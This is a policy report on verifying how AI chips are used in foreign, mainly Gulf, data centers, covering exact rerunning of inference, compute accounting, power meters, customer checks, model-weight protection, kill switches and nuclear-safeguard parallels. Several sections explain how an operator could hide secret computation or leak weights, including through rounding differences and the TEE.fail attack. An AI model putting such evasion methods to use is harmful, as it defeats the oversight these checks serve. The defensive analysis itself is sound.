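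An auditor who repeats a job on an ordinary processor may get a slightly different result even when the operator has done nothing wrong, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and different chips and software use different orders. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a statistical solution. The verifier first runs the declared model on trusted hardware to measure the harmless differences. It then scores each token in the operator's output and looks for differences too large for rounding to explain.

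If a verifier reruns a computation and accepts small rounding differences, a dishonest operator could exploit that margin. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the margin is usually unnecessary for inference. A verifier can reproduce the result exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together. Cankaya reproduced results from four types of Nvidia chip using a program that runs on ordinary processors, so the verifier may not need the same chips. The main exceptions were certain programs for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. The experiments covered only inference, so exact reproduction of training remains to be shown.

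Even an exact match does not show that the job was allowed, so someone still has to test the model or examine the requests. The operator may also have run jobs it never declared.

### Checking the work without exposing it

Repeating a job requires the tenant's model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two governments build and guard a small neutral data center where jobs can be repeated. The operator would send the selected files there encrypted, agreed software would repeat the work, and only the result of the check would leave the building. Baker and colleagues list building such a facility as work still to be done. An American tenant might accept this arrangement more easily than G42, which would have to believe that US officials could not copy its model.

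The verifier also needs a record that the operator cannot rewrite. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a gateway for all data entering or leaving a data center. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data and account for it. Optical splitters in the cables give each side its own copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not altered them, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

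The gateway makes it harder to send the results of secret work out of the building unnoticed, but it does not prevent the work itself. The gateway would be a serious obstacle for a foreign customer, and a smaller one for a host government whose staff could use the results on site or carry them out on a disk. Guards and cameras would have to cover the doors. Cankaya and colleagues expect the design to work for more than 100,000 chips and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far they have tested only a software simulation of parts of the design.

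An operator could hide data in the unexplained rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact matching would largely prevent such leaks.

A more intrusive device would sit beside each chip, in an enclosure that detects tampering, and save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device could reveal secret work directly. But every chip would need one, and the host would have to accept a device that can read its tenants' models.

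### A balance sheet for computation

An operator could pass every check on its declared work and run a secret job in the remaining time. The verifier therefore needs to compare the declared work with what the whole site could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and it resembles the balance used for nuclear material:

unexplained computation = possible computation − verified work − computation lost to verified idle time

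A cluster of 100,000 chips that each achieve 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 40 percent of their rated speed, could do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If verified jobs account for 90 percent of this and verified idle time for 5 percent, the remaining 5 percent is unaccounted for. That is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as 5,000 of the chips could do in the whole period.

A gap of this size is too small to hide a leading training run. It is well below the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 6 percent of the computation that Egan reports for Grok 4. But an operator could continue a secret run from one quarter to the next. At the same rate, the unexplained total would reach 10²⁶ after about 230 days, so the verifier should keep a running total rather than reset it each quarter. If training methods also improve at the rate Egan cites, a single quarter's gap would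 be enough in about 11 months to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

The gap already matters for other uses. It equals the work of 5,000 chips, about 17 times the number that a Chinese customer can rent without a license under the November rule. If each chip ran a finished model at 2,000 tokens per second, together they could produce 10 million tokens per second, enough to search large amounts of software for flaws. Adapting an existing model to a forbidden purpose also usually takes much less computation than training a new one.

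The problem is worse at larger sites, as it is in nuclear reprocessing. At a site with a million chips, 5 percent of capacity would be 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations a quarter, more than half the figure for Grok 4. To keep the gap below 10²⁵ operations a quarter, an operator would have to account for almost 99 percent of capacity at the 100,000-chip cluster and almost 99.9 percent at the larger site.

#### How accurate could the balance be?

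The figure for possible computation is the least certain part of the balance. If engineers achieved 50 percent of the rated speed but reported 40 percent, the cluster could do another 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations that would not appear in the accounts. That is five times the 5 percent gap. Baker and colleagues therefore list better estimates of achievable efficiency as a research problem.

The verifier could avoid some of this uncertainty by counting chip-hours instead of operations, because hours are easier to count. The cluster has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a 5 percent gap is 10.8 million, less than half of the about 28 million needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But an operator could still assign a full hour to a declared job that used only part of the chip's capacity.

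A verifier could measure the chips' energy use, since every operation uses some, but the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work a power meter would fail to rule out. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy needed for one operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly because some number formats take more energy than others. In one experiment, two runs used the same energy although one contained secret operations equal to 41 percent of the chip's rated capacity.

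In the worst case calculated, the figure was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because secret work in a simpler number format can run faster than the declared work. Repeating the declared work on trusted hardware would reduce the figure to 34 percent, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that is ready for use. With further restrictions on the kind of secret work and the state of the chip, the calculated figure fell to 5.9 percent.

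Even the lowest figure is too high for this balance, because it is a share of rated capacity, and the cluster achieves only 40 percent of that capacity. If the result for one chip held for all 100,000, a meter could miss about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the 5 percent gap. Energy readings are therefore a poor measure of how much work the chips did. The pattern of power use over time is more helpful. If a verifier finds no sign of training during the unexplained hours, there is less reason to suspect a secret training run, though the chips could still have been used for secret inference.

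### What the main studies agree on

The four broadest studies of these methods, published between 2024 and 2026, all treat chips as the best place to check what AI developers are doing. They also agree that most of the technical methods are not yet reliable against a determined government. Their timelines are hard to compare because each study addresses a slightly different question.

| Study | What is available soonest | Time needed for technical methods |
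|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Years of research for most; less than two years for one device that fits beside existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | No overall date; depends on substantial progress in research and infrastructure |
| Harack and colleagues | Existing confidential computing, for some chips | Rules on data center computation verifiable after five years of serious effort; external devices perhaps within months; new chip features in several years |
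| Ansari | Cloud records, rough power monitoring and inspections | 18 months to four years to develop secure meters in chips, then four years to spread |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices on network links, power and other sensors combined with repeated computations, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each would provide separate evidence, so a host that evaded one would still have to evade the others. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. They may work less well in the Gulf, where a foreign engineer whose right to stay depends on the employer would take a considerable risk by reporting a violation.

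The studies disagree most about how soon the technical layers could work. Harack and colleagues expect external devices to arrive much sooner than new features in chips, because engineers can build them with older manufacturing methods and both sides can inspect them more easily. Ansari stresses that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board brief, experts could not agree on whether verification hardware would work between governments at all. Their estimates ranged from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars.

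These studies are also less independent of each other than they look. Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage also helped write the six-layer study. Baker, Brundage, Harack and Scher all took part in the expert discussion that informed the UN brief.

Much of this work assumes that rival powers such as the United States and China would be checking each other. A supplier has more leverage over a host than rivals have over each other, because it can make monitoring equipment a condition of sale. Ansari argues that this equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

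The 2026 experiments have begun to fill gaps that earlier studies identified, particularly in recognizing training and repeating inference exactly. But the power experiments used single chips, groups of up to eight chips, or simulated data. A better test would be to fit meters to one hall of a working data center and pay a separate team to try to hide training there. An American-operated hall in Abu Dhabi would suit this well, because the operator already answers to US law and the host could see what the equipment reveals before accepting it elsewhere.

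## Can remote customers be checked and model weights protected?

A power meter can show that a tenant is training a model, but not who the tenant is or whether somebody later copies the model. Nuclear safeguards give little guidance on either problem. A government that wants to use another country's plutonium has to take it, which reduces the owner's stock. But a barred company can use chips in Abu Dhabi from an office in Shenzhen, and a thief can copy model weights without removing the original file, so an inspector who took inventory afterwards would find nothing missing in either case.

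The nearest nuclear parallel to the theft of model weights is the theft of designs. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied plans for uranium centrifuges and took them to Pakistan. Accounting for nuclear material could not have revealed this. But Pakistan needed years to build a plant from the plans, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable chips.

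### How an operator checks a customer

Banks have long had to find out who their customers are. Know-your-customer checks on computing power follow much the same steps:

1. **Identity.** The operator collects the company's registration papers, the names of its directors and the source of its payments, and compares them with government lists of barred parties.
2. **Ownership.** The operator traces the owners up to the ultimate parent and finds out where that parent has its headquarters. The November 2026 rule on large rentals depends on the answer.
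3. **Purpose.** The customer explains what it will compute, how many chips it needs and who else will use them. A small retailer that asks for 5,000 linked chips has some explaining to do.
4. **Continuing monitoring.** The operator compares the customer's actual use with that explanation, watches where people log in from, and repeats the ownership search if the company changes hands.
5. **Reports.** The operator keeps records for auditors and tells the government about suspicious customers.

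Renting out chips is in one respect easier to control than selling them. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that cloud companies can cut off a customer in real time. They can therefore end a barred customer's access as soon as they identify one, whereas a supplier usually can't recover a smuggled chip.

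An operator loses revenue when it reports a customer, so it has a reason not to investigate its customers closely. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Honest companies would find this useful. But an agreement with a host country would need to make the reports compulsory, because the operators of most concern are the least likely to report voluntarily.

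More is public about the checks on chips sold to China than about the checks in Qatar, because Commerce has published fairly specific terms for sales to China. Under the January 2026 policy, a buyer must screen remote users, and the application must describe the site's physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also confirm that weights trained on them will not go to any user not listed in the license unless BIS agrees, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

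### Resellers, subsidiaries and small rentals

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described how a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech, got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold the servers to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million, and Indosat had already arranged for INF Tech to use them. The chips never went to China, and the arrangement apparently broke no American rule at the time. INF Tech said it did no military research.

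The November 2026 rule would now require a license for a rental of this size, which is more than seven times its threshold. A basic ownership check would have identified the customer, because Indosat knew who it was dealing with.

One more company in the chain would have made the check much harder. If Indosat had rented the chips to a reseller in Singapore, its staff would have seen Singaporean directors and a Singaporean bank account. They would have learned about INF Tech only if the reseller named its customers truthfully. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have already reached cloud services through intermediaries in countries with loose rules. An operator can require every reseller to run the same checks and pass the names up the chain, but this works only if every reseller does so carefully.

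The ownership test also has gaps. A company that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore, and has no parent company, may fall outside the November rule even if most of its engineers stay in China. Login records could show where those engineers are, unless they connect through a server in a third country.

A customer can also divide its work among many small rentals. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the job's full size. For the November rule, that would mean about 76 H100s, or roughly ten ordinary AI servers. Many universities and startups rent that much. To connect the pieces of a divided job, cloud companies would have to compare payment details and login times across accounts, and nearly all the customers they monitored would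 be doing nothing wrong.

Some members of the group thought this worry exaggerated, because any threshold relevant to leading models would apply mainly to large, expensive clusters. That is true for training, but inference can run on scattered chips. A host government could limit the intrusion by keeping a register of who owns each medium-sized tenant. Officials could then add up an owner's rentals across operators without seeing what anyone computed.

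Better customer checks would also increase demand for smuggled chips. Tang and Tran expect companies that lose access to rented chips to try harder to obtain hardware, so a host that tightened its cloud rules would need to monitor chip shipments more closely as well.

### Is renting computing time an export?

For most of the past two decades, BIS held that giving a foreign customer remote access to computing power was not an export. It took the same view when a foreign customer used software on an American server but could not download it, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This reasoning suited a time when remote users mostly wanted ordinary business software, but it is much less convincing when a remote user can train a model that it could not have trained at home.

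BIS had already made an exception for the most dangerous purposes. In 2025 it warned that giving China access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The license requirement therefore depended largely on what the provider knew about the customer's purpose, which is the hardest of the five steps to verify.

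The rules on buying were much stricter than the rules on renting. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiaries are located, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a post on CM Trade Law, the law firm Crowell & Moring's international trade blog. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to buy an H100, but until November it could generally rent thousands of them from a nearby data center.

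The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle the legal question by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then require licenses and punish both the user and the company that provided access.

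Much of what the bill would add concerns data centers in the United States. The November rule controls chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on overseas data centers "quite doable", because Commerce can make them a condition of exporting the chips. It thought chips that never leave the country raised harder legal questions, and the bill would give BIS a clearer basis for regulating those chips.

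The definition covers any controlled item, including software. It also covers access that results from negligence as well as intent, although the bill leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged. Baker McKenzie expects the required finding of serious risk to keep some cloud services outside the rules. The definition also leaves a small gap, because a Chinese engineer who flew to Abu Dhabi and worked at a terminal inside the data center would apparently not be using the chips remotely.

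The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate then sent it to the Banking Committee, where it remains, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

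### What it takes to keep weights secret

Even a customer who passes every check may bring model weights worth stealing. A leading model's weights may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a finger. The operator has to protect them in storage, in transit between machines and while the chips are using them.

Encryption handles the first two cases well, but the third requires confidential computing. The developer can send its weights to Abu Dhabi encrypted and keep the key on a server in the United States. When a chip starts work, it sends a signed report of its identity and software, and the server releases the key only if the report is correct. If the developer loses confidence in the site, it can stop releasing keys.

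This arrangement protects weights better against a curious technician than against whoever controls the building. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys used to sign the processor's reports, and with those keys they could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host government can arrange more easily than a hacker can.

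Limits on staff access therefore matter as much as encryption. Technicians who replace parts should not be able to log in, and engineers who can log in should not be able to copy the weights on their own. Two people should have to approve any access to the unencrypted weights, and at least one of them should work for the developer. Old disks should be destroyed on site. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but an American company can vet an engineer in Ohio much more easily than a contractor in Doha.

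The operator can also control what data leaves the building. A group of 128 chips answering requests sends out only about one megabyte of text a second, so a thief who took over the group and used all its normal output would need almost 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model. But a site of 100,000 chips sends out that much text in about 21 minutes, so a limit on the whole building's traffic would protect very little. The limit has to apply to each group of chips, and monitors have to check that the outgoing data correspond to real requests.

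RAND's security levels grade these defenses by the attackers they should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

According to Belfield, no AI company had reached even the third security level in 2024, but a site in the Gulf needs at least the fourth because Chinese intelligence is an obvious threat there. If the developer also sees the host as a threat, even the fifth level may be too low, because the host can physically enter the site.

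#### Nuclear guards and data center guards

Nuclear cooperation leaves physical protection to the host. A 1980 international convention and IAEA recommendations grade nuclear material by how useful it would be to a thief. Two kilograms or more of separated plutonium falls into the top category, which requires the strongest guards and barriers. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's security only if the country invites them, and it cannot punish a country that ignores their advice.

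Relying on the host to guard nuclear material works tolerably well because neither the host nor the supplier wants terrorists to steal plutonium. Safeguards address the separate risk that the host government takes the plutonium for itself. With model weights, the two problems merge if the host might copy them, because its police would be guarding another country's secret from their own government. The sensible division is for the host to secure the site and the developer to hold the encryption keys.

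A graded standard could still carry over to model weights. The top category could cover the weights of the most capable unreleased models, and the lowest those of models that anyone may download, which need no secrecy. The categories would need frequent review, because this year's best model may be unremarkable in two years.

Another problem is that tenants who train their own models take the weights with them when they leave. BIS warned cloud companies in its *AI Diffusion Rule* that helping certain foreign customers to train an advanced model created a "substantial risk" that the weights would go abroad without a license, and that the cloud company might then share the blame. BIS repealed the controls on weights behind this warning in November 2026, so a host agreement would now have to specify cloud companies' obligations to the supplier when a tenant takes its model home.

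### Who should run the site, and which models belong there?

American officials prefer American operators, as the Qatar deal shows. These operators answer to American courts and have their own reasons to protect weights, since a theft in Doha would damage their business everywhere. But most of their technicians may be local residents, and their employees have to obey local police. Using an American operator therefore makes secret cooperation with the host less likely, but it doesn't make seizure or pressure on staff much harder.

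Hosts can reasonably object to relying on American companies. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. If a Saudi ministry kept its records in an American-run data center in Saudi Arabia, an American court could still order the company to hand them over. The ministry would also depend on a company that Washington could order to stop serving it. Tang and Tran warn that tighter customer checks can raise a country's fears of foreign spying and encourage it to build its own computing capacity. They are discussing China, but a Gulf government could draw the same conclusion.

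The safest place for a developer's best weights is a well-guarded site at home. Users abroad would hardly notice the distance, because a signal in optical fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, while a long answer from a model takes several seconds. The obstacle to serving them from home is the shortage of electricity there. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may also have to keep their data in their own country. A developer could meet much of this demand by sending smaller or older models abroad and keeping unreleased ones in the United States. It would lose less if the models abroad were stolen, though the host country would notice that it was not getting the best ones.

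"Data embassies" are one attempt to reconcile these interests. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state records in a Luxembourg data center, which local officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Gulf states have adapted the idea to attract foreign customers. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign customers' home laws to the data they store in Bahraini data centers. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, opened for comment in April 2025, would let foreign governments run data centers in the kingdom under their own laws.

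An American data hall with embassy status could ease some worries about Saudi or Emirati courts ordering access to weights. It would not protect the weights from thieves or from a government that had decided to break its promises. Data embassies could also weaken safeguards. If India ran a data embassy in Abu Dhabi on American chips, it could refuse to admit American inspectors, as at an ordinary embassy. The agreement that created the embassy would need to let inspectors count chips and read meters without giving them access to the data.

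### The strikes on Gulf data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

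Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into several "availability zones", separate data centers that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so backup plans that relied on a second local zone failed. Businesses including the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery service Talabat lost service. Many recovered within days by moving to AWS sites in Europe, Asia or the United States, though the app of the Abu Dhabi bank ADCB was still down when the business news site EnterpriseAM reported on the recovery.

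The sites themselves fared much worse. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS was replacing equipment but gave no date for reopening.

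A developer that keeps a copy of its weights at home would not lose the model in such an attack. But others could still get hold of the weights, because firefighters and repair crews enter a damaged building in a hurry and disks may lie in the rubble. This is a strong reason to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in another country. Tenants also have to move quickly, so an agreement should approve backup sites in advance. Otherwise an operator may have to choose between keeping a hospital's systems online and checking who owns the data center that offers to host them.

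A fire would also give a dishonest operator another way to write off working chips. Inspectors would want someone to seal the wreckage until they could count the chips in it, but that may be impossible while missile attacks continue.

Better protection would be expensive. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Just Security's analysis assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. At the 0.5 percent rate, war insurance for the $30 billion first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would cost $150 million a year.

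Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened the Stargate campus in a video. American operators make it easier for Washington to enforce its terms, but their presence gives Iran a reason to attack the campus in a war.

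## What happens when a host, or the supplier, stops keeping the bargain?

Inspectors can report that a host has broken its promises, but only governments can punish it. In the nuclear field this has usually taken years, and suppliers have recovered very little of what they sold. A chip supplier could act faster, so even hosts that have done nothing wrong have reason to fear being cut off.

### From an inspector's finding to sanctions

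When IAEA inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the government to explain it, and many cases end there. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the agency's director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors, which can call on the country to fix the problem. If the Board formally finds that the country has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires it to report this to the UN Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild, such as suspending technical assistance or asking for the return of equipment the agency provided. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

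Inspectors reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it used the material. The Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a halt to Iranian enrichment. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed in December. Iran had been enriching uranium in a string of 164 centrifuges since that spring. At its recent pace, the capacity of the largest AI data center would double six times in the three and a half years between the inspectors' report and the first sanctions.

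The United States never recovered the reactor or the fuel it had supplied to Iran under Atoms for Peace. The reactor still runs on a university campus in Tehran (Ganapathy, *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Washington stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution, but Argentina later sold Iran a new load. When that fuel began to run out, Iran cited the shortage as its reason for enriching uranium to 20 percent in 2010.

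The threat of sanctions and military force backs up the formal process. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but have deterred others, and cites Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States is very unlikely to bomb a data center in Qatar, where it has its largest air base in the region. Against a friendly host, it would have to rely mainly on what it can withhold.

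### What Canada could not take back from India

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. The United States sold India the heavy water that lets such a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised both countries that it would use their goods for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. On May 18, 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept that argument.

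Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, ended it in 1976 and signed a new agreement with India only in 2010. But it had no practical way to take back the working CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010 and produced roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The American heavy water also stayed in India.

The cut-off did more harm to India's electricity program than to its weapons work, because India already had the one reactor it needed to make bomb material. Canada had been helping to build a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which India finished on its own in 1981. Indian engineers then built many more reactors based on the Canadian design.

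Other buyers felt the consequences too. Exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and began the meetings that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Asterisk treats the Indian test as one of the shocks that strengthened a weak system over three decades.

### What a chip supplier could withhold

The United States has more ways to pressure a country hosting AI chips than Canada had to pressure India. The times below are rough estimates for a large site that is already running.

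| Lever | When the host would feel it | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | At the next planned delivery | All installed chips |
| Refusing spare parts | After about six months, when the spares run out | About 95 percent of the chips a year later |
| Refusing software updates | Over several months | Existing programs |
| Withdrawing American operators and models | Within hours or days | The hardware, once other engineers can run it |
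| Disabling chips remotely | Within minutes or weeks, depending on the design | Nothing, if the mechanism works |

The effect of refusing new chips depends on what the host wants. Suppose a host has a site as large as any in the world when deliveries stop, and 5 percent of its remaining chips fail each year. Suppose also that the largest site elsewhere keeps doubling every seven months, and that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the rate Egan cites.

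| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Capacity compared with the world's largest site | Models of a fixed ability that the host could train, compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 29% | 2.7 times as many |
| 2 | 90% | 8% | 7 times as many |
| 3 | 86% | 2% | 19 times as many |

A host trying to compete with the leading developers would therefore fall far behind within two years. But one that wants only a model good enough to find software flaws or simulate a weapon would become more capable each year, as long as it learned the better training methods. Cheap electricity would also let a Gulf host run old chips long after an American company had replaced them.

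The threat to withhold chips works best while a site is under construction, because the host has already paid for buildings and power lines that are useless without them. Commerce's deal with Qatar runs through 2028, so Washington will probably still have chips to withhold for another two years. It would have to restore the license requirement for approved Emirati companies before it could withhold chips from them, which BIS could do within days.

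A data center with 100,000 chips and a 5 percent annual failure rate would use up 2,500 spares in six months. After that, technicians could repair some servers with parts from others. The loss of servicing would hurt a chip factory much sooner, because chipmaking machines need regular attention from specialists. Congress hopes to put pressure on China's chip factories by restricting this servicing. Under the MATCH Act, one of the bills that lawmakers want to attach to the defense bill, companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, Faisal reports. Negotiators softened this from an outright ban.

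Withholding software updates would make it harder to run new kinds of models, but it would also leave known security holes open. Hackers could then attack every tenant at the site, including hospitals and American companies. A supplier could avoid some of this damage by withholding only new features and still providing security fixes.

Nvidia could help the government decide whom to refuse. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is requiring its monitoring software abroad and setting up a team for national security and global intelligence.

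**Operators.** Before leaving, American operators could close accounts, stop releasing encryption keys and erase the software that runs the cluster. The host would keep the chips, but its engineers might need weeks or months to make them work together again. The Soviet Union similarly withdrew its experts from China in 1960, but China still tested a bomb four years later. The Saudi agreement could lead to an American-run enrichment plant, which the Arms Control Association warns Saudi Arabia might seize if relations broke down. Withdrawing American operators would have little effect on a site that G42 or Humain ran itself.

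**Remote disabling.** A supplier could send a chip a shutdown command over the internet, but a host could block it by disconnecting the chip. An expiring license would be harder to evade. Each chip would run for, say, 30 days and then stop unless it received a new code signed by the supplier. A disconnected chip would also stop, because it couldn't receive the code. If the licenses' expiry dates were spread evenly, the chips would run for an average of 15 days after the supplier stopped sending codes.

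### The security case against a kill switch

Nvidia rejects any such mechanism in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer wrote in August 2025. At the time, some American lawmakers wanted more control over exported chips, and Chinese officials suspected that Washington already had such control. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, left room for remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

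NVIDIA's main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Anyone who stole the supplier's signing key, or found a flaw in the mechanism, could use it against every customer at once. If an attacker disabled Qatar's full allowance of 300,000 chips, the operators would lose about $14 million a day in rent at $2 per chip-hour. NVIDIA adds that hospitals use its GPUs in scanners and air traffic radar depends on them.

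The company cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and the government's ability to decrypt communications made users distrust it. The company also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can erase after a theft, because the owner chooses to use that feature.

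Some of these objections would not apply to an agreement between governments. A rule could cover only chips for large data centers and exclude those in hospital scanners. The host would also know about the mechanism and consent to it before delivery, whereas Nvidia mainly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. But a stolen key would still be a danger even if everyone knew about the mechanism and accepted it.

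Suspicion alone can reduce a supplier's sales. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that one existed, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports. A Gulf buyer would have the same worry about a mechanism that did exist.

A cautious design would slow chips down instead of stopping them and require signatures from two separate organizations. Licenses could renew automatically unless an agreed procedure had found a violation. These protections would make theft and political misuse harder, but they would also give a dishonest host more time to finish its work. The supplier could reserve the mechanism for outright seizure, where the violation is obvious without an inspection.

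### The fuel for Tarapur

India has its own complaint, that the United States broke a promise to supply reactor fuel. General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, under a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to supply their fuel for 30 years. India agreed to use only American fuel there, so it had no second supplier. The IAEA inspected the plant, and the plutonium for the 1974 explosion had come from elsewhere.

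After a two-year grace period, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 allowed fuel exports only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted against two shipments to India, but President Carter overruled it. Congress could block the shipments only if both chambers objected. The House voted 298 to 98 to block them, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them proceed.

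The United States and India settled the dispute in 1982 by letting France take over the fuel supply. Americans could reply that India's own explosion had made the new law necessary. But the United States had stopped supplying a plant where nobody had found a violation. India argued that this released it from some of its promises about the used fuel. A supplier that breaks its side of a bargain may therefore lose rights over goods it has already delivered.

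India remembered Tarapur when it negotiated its 2008 agreement. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that would last for the lifetime of the reactors, and to bring together other supplier countries if deliveries stopped. A country hosting AI chips could ask for the second promise, though few other countries could supply them. A reserve of chips would be of little use, because after two years in storage its capacity relative to the world's largest site would be only about a tenth of what it was at the start.

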